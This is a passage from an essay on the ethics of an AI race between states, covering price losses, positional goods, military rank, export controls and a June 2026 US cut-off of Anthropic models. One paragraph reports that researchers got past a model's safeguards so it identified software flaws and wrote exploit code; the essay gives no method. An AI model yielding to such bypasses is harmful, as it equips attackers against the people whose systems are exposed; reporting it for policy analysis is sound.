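| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
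| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Cerutti and colleagues compare their results with a world in which AI adds nothing to productivity, which is close to the no-race baseline. Every region gains, but low-income countries gain half as much as the United States, so they lose only in relative terms. The paper also considers a case in which poorer countries cannot easily get chips, data and other things that AI needs. It assumes that this would halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of all emerging economies except China. Those countries' GDP would still rise, but by about one percentage point less on average.

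This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the method gives every region a productivity gain at the outset and the model leaves out most of the ways AI could make a country poorer. It doesn't model unemployment explicitly, so it doesn't count the insurance clerks who never find another job. Nobody in the model owns foreign companies, so profits can't move to the leader that way. The model does include trade and its prices, and it is somewhat reassuring that these didn't push any region into a loss. But its three broad sectors are too coarse to show what happens to a country that depends on call centres. The larger productivity effect also looks rather small now, given how much AI has improved since Cerutti and colleagues published their estimates in April 2025. More powerful AI would presumably bring larger gains, but it would also displace more exports.

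Other institutions reach similar conclusions. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* in December 2025. It covers 56 economies and 16 industries, and combines each industry's exposure to AI with each country's readiness to use it. *Who benefits from generative AI*, a SUERF policy brief on the results, concludes that advanced economies will gain more in the short run. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD study, attributes poorer countries' smaller gains to their having fewer knowledge-intensive services. The World Trade Organization expects AI to raise global GDP by 12 to 13% by 2040, as Entrepreneur India reported, but expects the gains to be unequal unless countries invest in skills and digital infrastructure.

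The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is both more hopeful and more worried. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), it estimated that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Ten years of that extra growth would make the region more than 20% richer than it would otherwise have been, whereas Cerutti and colleagues projected a gain of 3% for emerging Asia. The estimates are so far apart that the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

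UNDP worries that countries are starting from such different positions. According to its report *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people in some rich countries already use AI, but only about 5% do in many low-income ones. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers may lose their jobs and governments lack the money to support them. Those workers would be worse off than before, but he doesn't predict that either country will become poorer overall.

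The published estimates mostly project relative losses for countries, though some people in those countries could lose a great deal. Samuelson's example shows that an absolute loss for a whole country is possible. Such a loss seems most likely in countries that earn much of their income from a service AI can now perform.

### Can a loss through prices be a wrong?

Society may lose nothing when a loss arrives only through prices, as with Posner's petrol stations, but the loser may still have a complaint. One way to judge that complaint is by what it would require of other people. In Samuelson's original example, Americans could keep their income of 1.0 only if the Chinese agreed to go on writing software badly and to live on 0.1 instead of 0.2, which would be an outrageous thing to ask. If the roles are reversed, the Chinese would be asking Americans to stay at 1.0 instead of rising to 2.0,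 so that people on 0.1 did not have to live on 0.05. This sounds much more reasonable, although the loss comes about in the same way.

The two cases differ in how poor the loser is and how much the winner would have to give up. A price change can therefore need a justification even if nobody has a right to any particular price. A poor country that makes a rich one poorer by learning to do its work has a better justification than a rich country that does the same to a poor one. In the reversed example, the Chinese could fairly ask for some help, even if they couldn't fairly ask Americans to stop improving.

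Buyers' gains strengthen the case against asking the leader to stop selling its AI. If the leader kept its AI off the market to protect call centres in Manila, the bank in Nairobi and its customers would pay more. Some of those customers are poorer than the call centre workers. Manila's complaint therefore conflicts with the customers' interests as well as the leader's profits.

But the leader must not count these gains twice. Samuelson anticipated the reply that Americans would at least enjoy cheaper imports, and answered that his figures already included any such benefit. Likewise, if a bystander's income falls to 95 and that figure already includes everything its people save by buying cheap AI, the leader cannot cite those savings as a reason not to worry about the loss.

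The buyers who gain are often different people from the workers who lose. If a bystander country's income rises to 130, a translator who loses her job there has been harmed, but her government can tax the winners to compensate her. Samuelson complained that economists were too easily satisfied with showing that the winners *could* compensate the losers. He compared this to Marie Antoinette saying that the peasants should eat cake, when nobody sent them sugar and flour. Still, the translator's strongest complaint in this case seems to be against her own government.

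When a country has fallen from 110 to 95, its winners have gained less than its losers have lost, so its government cannot fully compensate the losers by redistributing money at home. Full compensation would require money from abroad. This is why it matters whether a loss is absolute or only relative. A country that has gained less than the leader can still compensate its own losers, but a country that has become poorer than it would have been may not be able to.

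The leader can weaken the complaint by selling its AI. If displaced exports cost the bystander 15 and access to AI is worth 20, the bystander ends up at 115, slightly better off than it would have been without the race. If the leader takes over the exports but refuses to sell the bystander its AI, the bystander has only the loss, and the leader can't defend itself by pointing to what buyers gain.

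## Is falling in rank a loss in itself?

Suppose the bystander sells less abroad but buys the leader's AI and ends up with an income of 115, while the leader's income rises to 800. The race hasn't made the bystander poorer, but its government may still complain that the country counts for less in the world than it used to. Whether that is a real loss depends on why the country wanted its rank.

### Positional goods

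The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of a positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define positional goods as those whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on where those people stand in the distribution (Brighouse 2004, *More on Positional Goods*). Falling in rank can therefore cause an absolute loss. A degree is worth less to a job applicant when the other applicants have better ones, and if she doesn't get the job, she loses a salary as well as a place in a ranking.

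Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, distinguishes goods like a degree from goods like first place in a race. He calls a degree "position-sensitive" because its value depends on other people's degrees only as long as employers prefer the most educated candidate. If employers hired by lottery, other people's degrees would no longer affect its value. First place is "position-defined" because it consists in finishing ahead of everyone else, so the runners could not all have it even if they all got gold medals.

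Many goods are hardly positional. Drissen and Engelen give the example of research time, which is useful to a scientist however much of it her colleagues have. Similarly, a vaccine protects a child in La Paz just as well when children in Boston have a better one.

National prestige is position-defined, at least when it means being admired as the world's leading country. Military strength is position-sensitive, because what an army can do depends on the forces it may have to fight. Bargaining power is also position-sensitive, because a government gets its way more easily when the other side needs the deal more than it does. Influence over technical standards is partly positional. Every country gains if AI systems exchange data in the same format, whoever designed it, but the country whose firms already use that format avoids the cost of switching.

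### More interceptors and less safety

Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, and its neighbour has 100 missiles. The neighbour then becomes the AI leader, and its automated factories increase its stock to 1,000 missiles. Meanwhile, the country increases its own stock to 150 interceptors. It has more interceptors than before, but 850 missiles would now get through in an all-out attack, where previously none would have.

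Falling behind in weapons can lower a country's rank and also make its people less safe in absolute terms. The people threatened by the 850 missiles are in more danger than they used to be, even if they never compare their country with any other. If both stocks would have stayed about level without a race, they are also worse off than they would have been without one.

Falling in rank need not be a loss in itself, however. The same 150 interceptors make the country safer against a third state that still has 120 missiles. Numbers also matter less between nuclear powers, because a country that could still destroy an attacker's cities after a first strike does not need as many warheads as the attacker.

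In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could remove the protection of a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish such a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones but could not disarm a nuclear power. A nuclear-armed rival would then keep its last line of defence, but most bystanders have no such defence.

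A country can also lose from military weakness without anyone attacking it. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide how much to arm and whether to attack. In his model, arms also influence how the two states settle their disputes. A government that would lose a war over a fishing ground may therefore give up some of the fish at the negotiating table. (Whether being exposed to a stronger state's power is a harm even when that state asks for nothing is a separate question.)

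### Who gains more?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much governments mind when others gain more. Liberal institutionalists think states care mainly about their own gains, and that international institutions can help them cooperate. Realists emphasise that no higher authority protects states from one another. The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" rather than "Will both of us gain?", because the state that gains more may use its extra gain to damage or destroy the other.

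Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defends the realist view. He calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they don't all want to be on top, but they all fear that others will rise above them. He expresses the value of a deal to a state as:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. Suppose a deal on AI would bring a rival 10 and the leader 30. If k is 0, the rival cares only about its own gain, and the deal is worth 10 to it. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth nothing to the rival. If k is 1, the deal is worth −10, and the rival will refuse it even though the deal would make it richer.

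Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern about relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states, but shows that it matters much less when there are more states. In a group of ten countries with 100 units each, two might consider a deal that would give one 10 and the other 14. The country that gains 10 would fall 4 behind its partner but move 10 ahead of the other eight. If it refuses, its partner may make the deal with one of the other eight.

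Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replies that states compare percentage gains, and that the number of states usually grows because one of them breaks up. On those assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions. Grieco also objected to Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal answered in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, with a further proof that his result did not depend on the ones that worried Grieco.

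Snidal's argument is only partly reassuring about an AI race. He allows that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more important than the rest, and the United States and China fit that description. His argument is more reassuring about dealings between states outside the race. Bolivia, for example, has little reason to turn down a useful AI partnership with Peru just because Peru would gain slightly more.

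Neither Grieco's formula nor Snidal's result explains why a government would care about the gap. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces this concern to the constraints governments face, above all whether another state could profit by using force against them. His explanation doesn't require governments to be envious.

For example, suppose countries A and B have 100 units of power each, and a deal would raise A to 110 and B to 150. If a country can gain from war whenever it is at least 1.3 times as strong as its victim, A should refuse the deal, because B would then be 1.36 times as strong. If a country can gain from war only when it is at least twice as strong, A can safely accept the deal and gain 10 units. A's government wants the same things in both cases, but in the first case it has to worry about invasion.

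In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell criticises Grieco for apparently claiming that every model must build a dislike of gaps into what states want. Powell's explanation seems better because it predicts when governments will mind gaps, but some of Grieco's own examples don't fit it well. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation during the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then dropped its opposition as it grew more confident of getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden. Sweden also helped by offering most of the money for a Nordic development bank, much of which was to support Norwegian industry. Norway may just have wanted a fair split, since it was not afraid that Sweden would invade.

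Sometimes one side can gain only what the other gives up. Miller (2024) uses the border dispute between India and China as an example in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. If India accepts the existing line, China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. Both countries can, however, have more money and medicine.

A relative loss therefore matters most where one side might use force against the other. If Sweden took a large lead in AI, Norwegians could buy Swedish software. A Chinese or American government that fell far behind the other would have more to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that built and controlled a highly capable AI would directly threaten the survival of its peers, and they expect those peers to consider sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They point out that Bertrand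 Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

If they are right, a rival that complains about falling behind has more at stake than pride. But its complaint is still about danger, and would lose most of its force if the leader could make itself credibly harmless. The leader has its own reason to try, since a frightened rival might attack first.

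### What is prestige worth?

Governments will pay a lot for rank, even in a race to do something they have little use for. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether there was a space programme with dramatic results that America could win. The next year he told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space. The Apollo Moon programme cost about $25 billion.

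This is good evidence that leaders want status, but it does little to show that people suffer without it. Soviet leaders were presumably embarrassed to lose the race to the Moon, but it is hard to name a Soviet family that became poorer or less safe because the Americans got there first. Many Soviet citizens may have been disappointed, which is a real setback if they cared a great deal. But a man who wants to be the richest person in his village is also disappointed when his neighbour's business does well, and the neighbour hardly needs to justify that success to him.

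A complaint about rank alone also implies, strangely, that a government should be pleased by a disaster that makes its country poorer but returns it to first place. Suppose a country leads the world with an income of 500 per person, and its nearest competitor has 480. The competitor wins the AI race and rises to 800, while the former leader rises to 600. Then a solar storm wrecks both countries' data centres and power grids, leaving the winner at 400 and the former leader at 450. The former leader is first again, but both countries are poorer than they were before the race.

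Philosophers call taking something from the better off without benefiting anyone else "levelling down". As Cass notes, the levelling-down objection has led many of them to give up equality as an aim. Some prefer to make sure everyone has enough, and others to give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. A defender of rank could reply that the storm made things better in one respect and worse in others. That is consistent, but it leaves unclear whose life got better, apart from the lives of people who enjoy being first.

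The objection is much weaker against complaints about military strength, because taking weapons from the leader can benefit someone else. If a treaty cut the leader's missiles from 1,000 to 150, the neighbour with 150 interceptors would be safe again without receiving any weapons. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues more generally that anyone who cares about people's absolute well-being has a reason to equalise positional goods, even if they don't value equality itself.

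Equality may not be the only remedy, or the best one. According to Cass, Freiman also argues that unequal education can help the less educated if it creates enough new jobs. Another option is to weaken the link between a person's rank and what she gets, for example by making employers ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need. Countries could similarly send disputes over fishing grounds to a court whose judgments both sides obey, so that the leader could keep its AI without its lead deciding who gets the fish.

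### Self-respect and a say in the rules

The best argument that status matters is that other people's opinion of you can affect your life. Cass quotes Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a labourer in Smith's day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Cass also takes a more recent case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Officials had turned away a woman who wanted her granddaughter's welfare payments restored, but her neighbour, an African American woman in designer clothes, then succeeded, apparently because of how she was dressed.

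Cass points out that shame and exclusion are different problems. The labourer might not care what people think of his shirt, but he still suffers if nobody will hire him without one. The argument from shame seems weak when applied to countries, because people tend to compare themselves with those around them and to value what they are good at. A nurse in Oslo, for example, probably doesn't think less of herself because the best AI company is in California.

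Exclusion is a more serious worry. A delegate from a country without advanced AI may find that nobody at an AI safety conference answers her points, and her fellow citizens may then have to live under rules that suit somebody else. Cass observes that countries already rank people this way through passports, some of which let their holders travel much more freely than others.

Cass argues that citizens of one state should have equal civic status, meaning a publicly known equal rank under its institutions that expresses respect for them as equals. They can still receive unequal esteem. A famous musician may be admired far more than her neighbours, but she should not get extra votes. Cass bases this equality on the respect a state owes its members, and there is no world state that could owe Bolivians the same respect. Still, if an AI leader and other countries make rules that bind everyone,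 people everywhere have good reason to want a say in them.

A country that loses its say in common rules has lost something important, because the rules affect how its people live. This gives it a claim to be heard, but doesn't entitle it to be first. The leader can satisfy that claim by giving other countries seats and votes on the bodies that set the rules. It can do this while staying far ahead, and could even do it without losing any admiration for its AI.

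### Does a former leader have a claim to its old rank?

On the historical account of harm, a country that used to lead seems to have a stronger complaint than one that was never near the top, because it has lost something it had. But its lead required other countries to rank below it. Cass cites Rawls's remark that anyone who seeks higher status in effect supports a scheme in which others have lower status. A country that was content with such a scheme for decades has little ground to object to it after falling to second.

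A country that has lost first place may have other complaints that don't depend on its having once been first. If the new leader stole its research or sabotaged its laboratories, it can object to that, as a country in tenth place could. If allies promised to defend it, they should keep their promise even though the country has since become weaker. If its people are now in danger, they have the same claim to safety as people anywhere else.

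Former leaders sometimes keep their privileges. Britain and France have had permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council since 1945, and each can block any amendment to the Charter that would take its own away. India, with about twenty times Britain's population, has neither a permanent seat nor a veto. Britain has a legal right to its place, but its former power is not a good enough reason for it to have a veto when India does not.

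## Is cutting off access a harm or a benefit withheld?

A bystander country that loses exports to the AI leader can make up the loss by buying the leader's AI, but only while the leader keeps selling it. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models for eighteen days, which alarmed even its allies.

A leader can leave foreigners without a technology in several ways. Suppose a hospital in Quito wants AI that reads X-rays. The leader might never offer to sell the hospital a system. It might supply one for five years and then cut off access. It might stop a Korean company from selling the hospital a similar system. Or it might break into the hospital's computers and wreck a system the hospital's engineers built.

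Never offering the hospital the AI is the clearest case of withholding a benefit. The hospital is as well off as it would have been without a race, like the patients of Nozick's medical researcher. Wrecking the hospital's own system is a harm on almost any account, because the hospital loses something it had and had a right to.

Stopping the Korean company resembles stopping a surgeon who is about to cure someone's blindness. A leader that interferes with the company's sales is not keeping anything of its own, so the right comparison is with what the company would have supplied. If its AI would have raised the bystander's income from 110 to 130, the leader has cost the bystander 20. The no-race baseline can hide this loss, because the Korean system might not exist if nobody had raced to build AI. That baseline is useful for testing a leader's claim that it has only kept what it built.

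Ending a supply is harder to classify, because the result depends on what the customer did in the meantime. If a bystander country at 130 loses access and goes back to its old ways of working, it falls to 110 and has lost only what it gained from the leader. But if the hospital stopped training radiologists when the AI arrived, and other employers did much the same, the country might fall to 100, which is 10 lower than if the leader had never sold it anything.

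### Eighteen days in June

The American company Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could have used it to break into computers, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to about 50 organisations, which were to find and fix the flaws in their own software first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join. The Free Press Journal named India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

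On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 was the same model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described this as the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. It left its other models running, so organisations that had recently received the older Mythos Preview may have kept it.

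Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little out of foreign hands. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported a broader worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse such models.

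On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesman as saying that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security." The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

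G7 leaders met in France while the order was in force. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of such models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, the French government thought it was also dangerous to deny the models to allies who needed them to protect their energy, water and health networks. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made a similar point, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. In Canada, whose government had received access to Mythos earlier that month, the head of the AI company Cohere called the order a "massive wake-up call", according to Rieger's (2026) *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*.

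Analysts mostly worried about dependence. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) concluded that much of the world relies on the "whims" of the American government for access to the best AI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and noted that models like Mythos can help people defend computer systems anywhere. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access. The cut-off lasted only eighteen days, and these judgements are about what a longer one could do to a country.

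The policy changed again in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that looks for dangers in AI, could test them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain stood to lose early warning of dangers that could affect its people, a more serious loss than waiting for a product.

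### Taking back help

McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) is the best-known philosophical account of cases like the June order. McMahan asks when removing someone's protection counts as killing them and when it counts as merely letting them die. In one case, a Dutch boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger. Nobody comes to help, and after many hours he gets bored and hungry and goes home. The dike bursts and the flood kills many people. McMahan thinks the boy lets them die. In another case, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then removes the seal a year later. McMahan thinks the worker kills the people who drink the water.

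The boy and the worker each remove a barrier they put there themselves. But the boy had to keep holding back the water, whereas the worker's seal protected people without any further help from him. It also matters who provided the help and whether it was already working. If a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter himself moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the first one die.

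The June order is hard to classify by who provided the help, because Anthropic had built the models and wanted to keep supplying them, and the government stopped it. A government doesn't own a company's products just because the company is in its territory, so America wasn't simply taking back its own help, although the remark about American companies suggests that the White House sees it that way. A better defence is that the government is responsible for dangerous exports. Few people would object if it stopped a chemical company from shipping nerve gas abroad. This defence accepts that the government interfered and tries to justify the interference, so its strength depends on the evidence of danger.

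The models were more like the boy's finger than the seal. Foreigners could use Fable 5 only while Anthropic kept providing the computers it runs on and answering their requests. An open-weight model is more like the seal, because the Ugandan developer who built Sunflower on Alibaba's Qwen can run it without further help from Alibaba. If the Chinese government somehow disabled the copies in Uganda, it would be destroying something, even though the model came from China. The repairs that Anthropic's partners made with Mythos Preview also resemble the seal, and the June order didn't undo them.

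Some foreigners had never received the help. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported on 16 June that no European bank had yet received Mythos. Users of Fable 5 lost access three days after its release, which is hardly enough time for a hospital to have replaced its radiologists with it.

By McMahan's test, then, most foreigners lost help that somebody had to keep giving, although the government that ended the help wasn't providing it. This doesn't make the order permissible, because letting people die is often wrong, and any survivors of the flood would have a complaint against the Dutch boy.

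### When does reliance create a claim?

People can also give up alternatives because they expect help to continue. Suppose two people swim out to save a drowning man, and one turns back because the other already has hold of him. If the remaining rescuer then lets go, the man is worse off than if that rescuer had stayed on the beach, because the other swimmer would have reached him. Similarly, a country that lets its own experts go because it expects to keep buying foreign AI is worse off when it loses access than if it had never been able to buy it.

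Relying on something doesn't by itself create a claim to keep it. According to a popular story, the people of Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk. Kant had not invited them to do this, so he would not have wronged them by staying in.

Governments sometimes invite reliance. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court heard a case about a tug that ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The court said the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse there, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. The case concerned carelessness, so it doesn't show that a government must keep a lighthouse open for ever, and a government can close one if it tells sailors first.

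Scanlon defends a similar principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If I have led you to expect something of me, and I have good reason to believe you will suffer a significant loss by relying on it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. A timely warning or compensation may be enough, whereas a promise would require me to do what I said I would. On this view, a leader that has encouraged other countries to depend on its AI may stop selling it, but not abruptly and without warning. It may be excused in an emergency if a warning would give an attacker time to act.

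The American government has encouraged other countries to depend on its AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and software to all countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that they would otherwise turn to America's rivals. The government has urged its allies to buy American AI rather than Chinese, so if it cut them off, it would be in a weak position to tell them they should have found other suppliers.

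In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a Wisconsin baker sold his bakery because a supermarket chain had assured him that $18,000 would be enough to get him a store of his own. The chain kept raising the figure, and the deal collapsed. The court let him recover what he had lost by relying on the assurances, but not the profits he would have made from the store. By that measure, if a bystander falls from 130 to 100 when the leader cuts it off, and would have been at 110 had it never relied on the leader, it can claim 10 rather than the full 30.

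A contract or treaty could support the larger claim by giving a country a right to the supply itself. In June, foreign customers' contracts were with Anthropic, which had to obey the government. The G7 governments discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. If the United States had signed such an agreement and then broken it, the other countries could have complained about the broken promise without having to show that they were worse off than before.

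A claim from reliance holds only if it was reasonable for the customer to rely on the supplier. After June 2026, a government can no longer say it had no idea that America might cut it off. This seems perverse, because it gives the leader a better excuse for the next cut-off than it had for the last one. But a warning helps only those who can act on it. France can invest in its own AI companies, while Bolivia can do little more than choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

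### Stopping other people from selling

When the United States restricts its own companies, it is at least dealing with American products. Its controls on computer chips also affect products that other countries help make. AI companies train their models on advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC uses machines from several countries, including the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits.

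Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence for selling the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It also restricts Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The department has tightened and loosened these rules several times. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and began deciding case by case, but it kept the presumption for more powerful chips. In October 2026 Winter-Levy still counted the controls among the things that could preserve the American lead.

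Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States also claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or machinery. A Taiwanese company that makes chips in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may therefore need permission from the US government. In 2020 the department used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 it extended the rule to some foreign chipmaking machines, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls.

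The American government justifies the controls on security grounds, saying that China uses advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens in ways that abuse their rights. This would be a good reason for blocking a third party's sales. If a Swiss company wanted to sell a dictator equipment for enriching uranium, few people would say that other countries had to allow the sale because the equipment wasn't theirs.

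China replies that the United States is abusing export controls to protect its technological supremacy, and it complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States answered that the organisation should not judge questions of national security. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had already given China's view some support that September. He said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that in advanced chips America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim is much broader than keeping chips out of missiles. A Chinese laboratory that wants to train a model to detect cancer needs the same chips as an army, so it loses access to them too.

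Blocking third parties to slow a rival down is friction competition, so the leader can't defend it with Dworkin's swimmers. It also can't say that it is only withholding a benefit, at least where the chips are Taiwanese. It has to argue that the harm is justified, and that argument is much stronger for chips that go to weapons laboratories than for chips that go to hospitals. It may well be true, as a defender will say, that nobody can tell where the chips end up once they are in China. In that case, the security gain has to be large enough to outweigh the civilian losses as well.

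The government could also argue that the Taiwanese chips are partly American, because TSMC makes them with American machines. A toolmaker may sell a lathe on condition that the buyer makes no parts for a certain customer, and a buyer who dislikes the condition can go elsewhere. But the 2020 rule also covered chips from machines that TSMC had already bought and installed, and a buyer could reasonably refuse a condition that the toolmaker added years after the sale. The Dutch controls are easier to defend, to the extent that the Netherlands adopted them freely, since a country may refuse to export its own machines.

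Countries that are not rivals of the United States have nearly faced similar limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close allies, but not India, Switzerland or Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The security case was weaker than for limits on China, because hardly anyone saw a country like Switzerland as a military threat. The main worry was that chips would pass through such countries to China, and a government could address that by inspecting data centres without limiting what a Swiss hospital may use.

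### The only water hole

Nozick lets the researcher keep his drug, but he limits what the owner of a desert's only water hole may charge. The limit applies even if the owner broke no rule when he took one hole among many, and the others later dried up through no fault of his. Similarly, the owner of the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

AI that reads X-rays is like the researcher's drug, but AI that defends computers may be more like the water hole. A water company can now protect itself reasonably well with competent staff and regular software updates. If attackers get AI that finds flaws faster than people can fix them, those defences will no longer work, and the company may be safe only if it has equally good AI. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought those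 companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

An AI leader might point to an exception that Nozick allows, which is that the case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because of special precautions he took. The leader's engineers built its defensive AI, so it doesn't have that AI by luck. But the leader also helped create the need for it, because the race that produced AI for defenders also produced AI for attackers, often in the same model. The leader is like a landowner who drills a deep well and lowers the water table, so that his neighbours' wells run dry. They had water before he drilled, and he can't refuse to sell them any on the ground that he dug the well himself.

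A bystander that suffers such attacks and can't buy a defence is worse off than it would have been without a race. The attackers deserve most of the blame, but the leader has contributed to the danger. Its refusal is therefore no longer like that of the researcher, whose patients were ill before he invented anything. The leader can object that somebody else would have built the attackers' tools anyway, but this is the same excuse the second killer gave.

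Whether the leader harms other countries by refusing them access also depends on whether they can get comparable AI elsewhere. Winter-Levy uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a country that can't get American AI can defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model, and an American refusal does little damage. Anthropic's finding that Kimi could match Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report suggests that the gap is small for routine work. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Smaller countries could try to build their own alternative together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cybersecurity crises taught them that they are stronger together.

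A model that finds software flaws can be turned against its owner more easily than water can, so a leader has a reason to refuse access that Nozick's landowner lacks, especially when the customer is a rival with many hackers. Even the owner of the only water hole may refuse someone who intends to poison it.

But the landowner can sell water by the bucket without handing over the well. Similarly, a leader can search other countries' software for flaws and send them the repairs without giving them the model. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Help with repairs may therefore be worth more to the hospital in Quito than access to Mythos. The leader could send repairs to a rival's hospitals too, because patching an X-ray machine doesn't help the rival attack a foreign power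 grid. A leader that held repairs back so that its own hackers could still get in would be doing more than withholding a benefit.

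## Is a country harmed when another becomes able to coerce it?

Suppose the bystander buys the leader's AI and its income rises to 130, which is 20 more than it would have had without a race. Its hospitals and schools have never worked better. But the leader's systems could now black out its cities and ground its air force within an hour, and nobody in the bystander's government could prevent it. The leader could therefore force almost any decision on the country, from closing a port to changing a tax. So far it has asked for nothing. (Whether AI could really give one country that much power is a separate question.)

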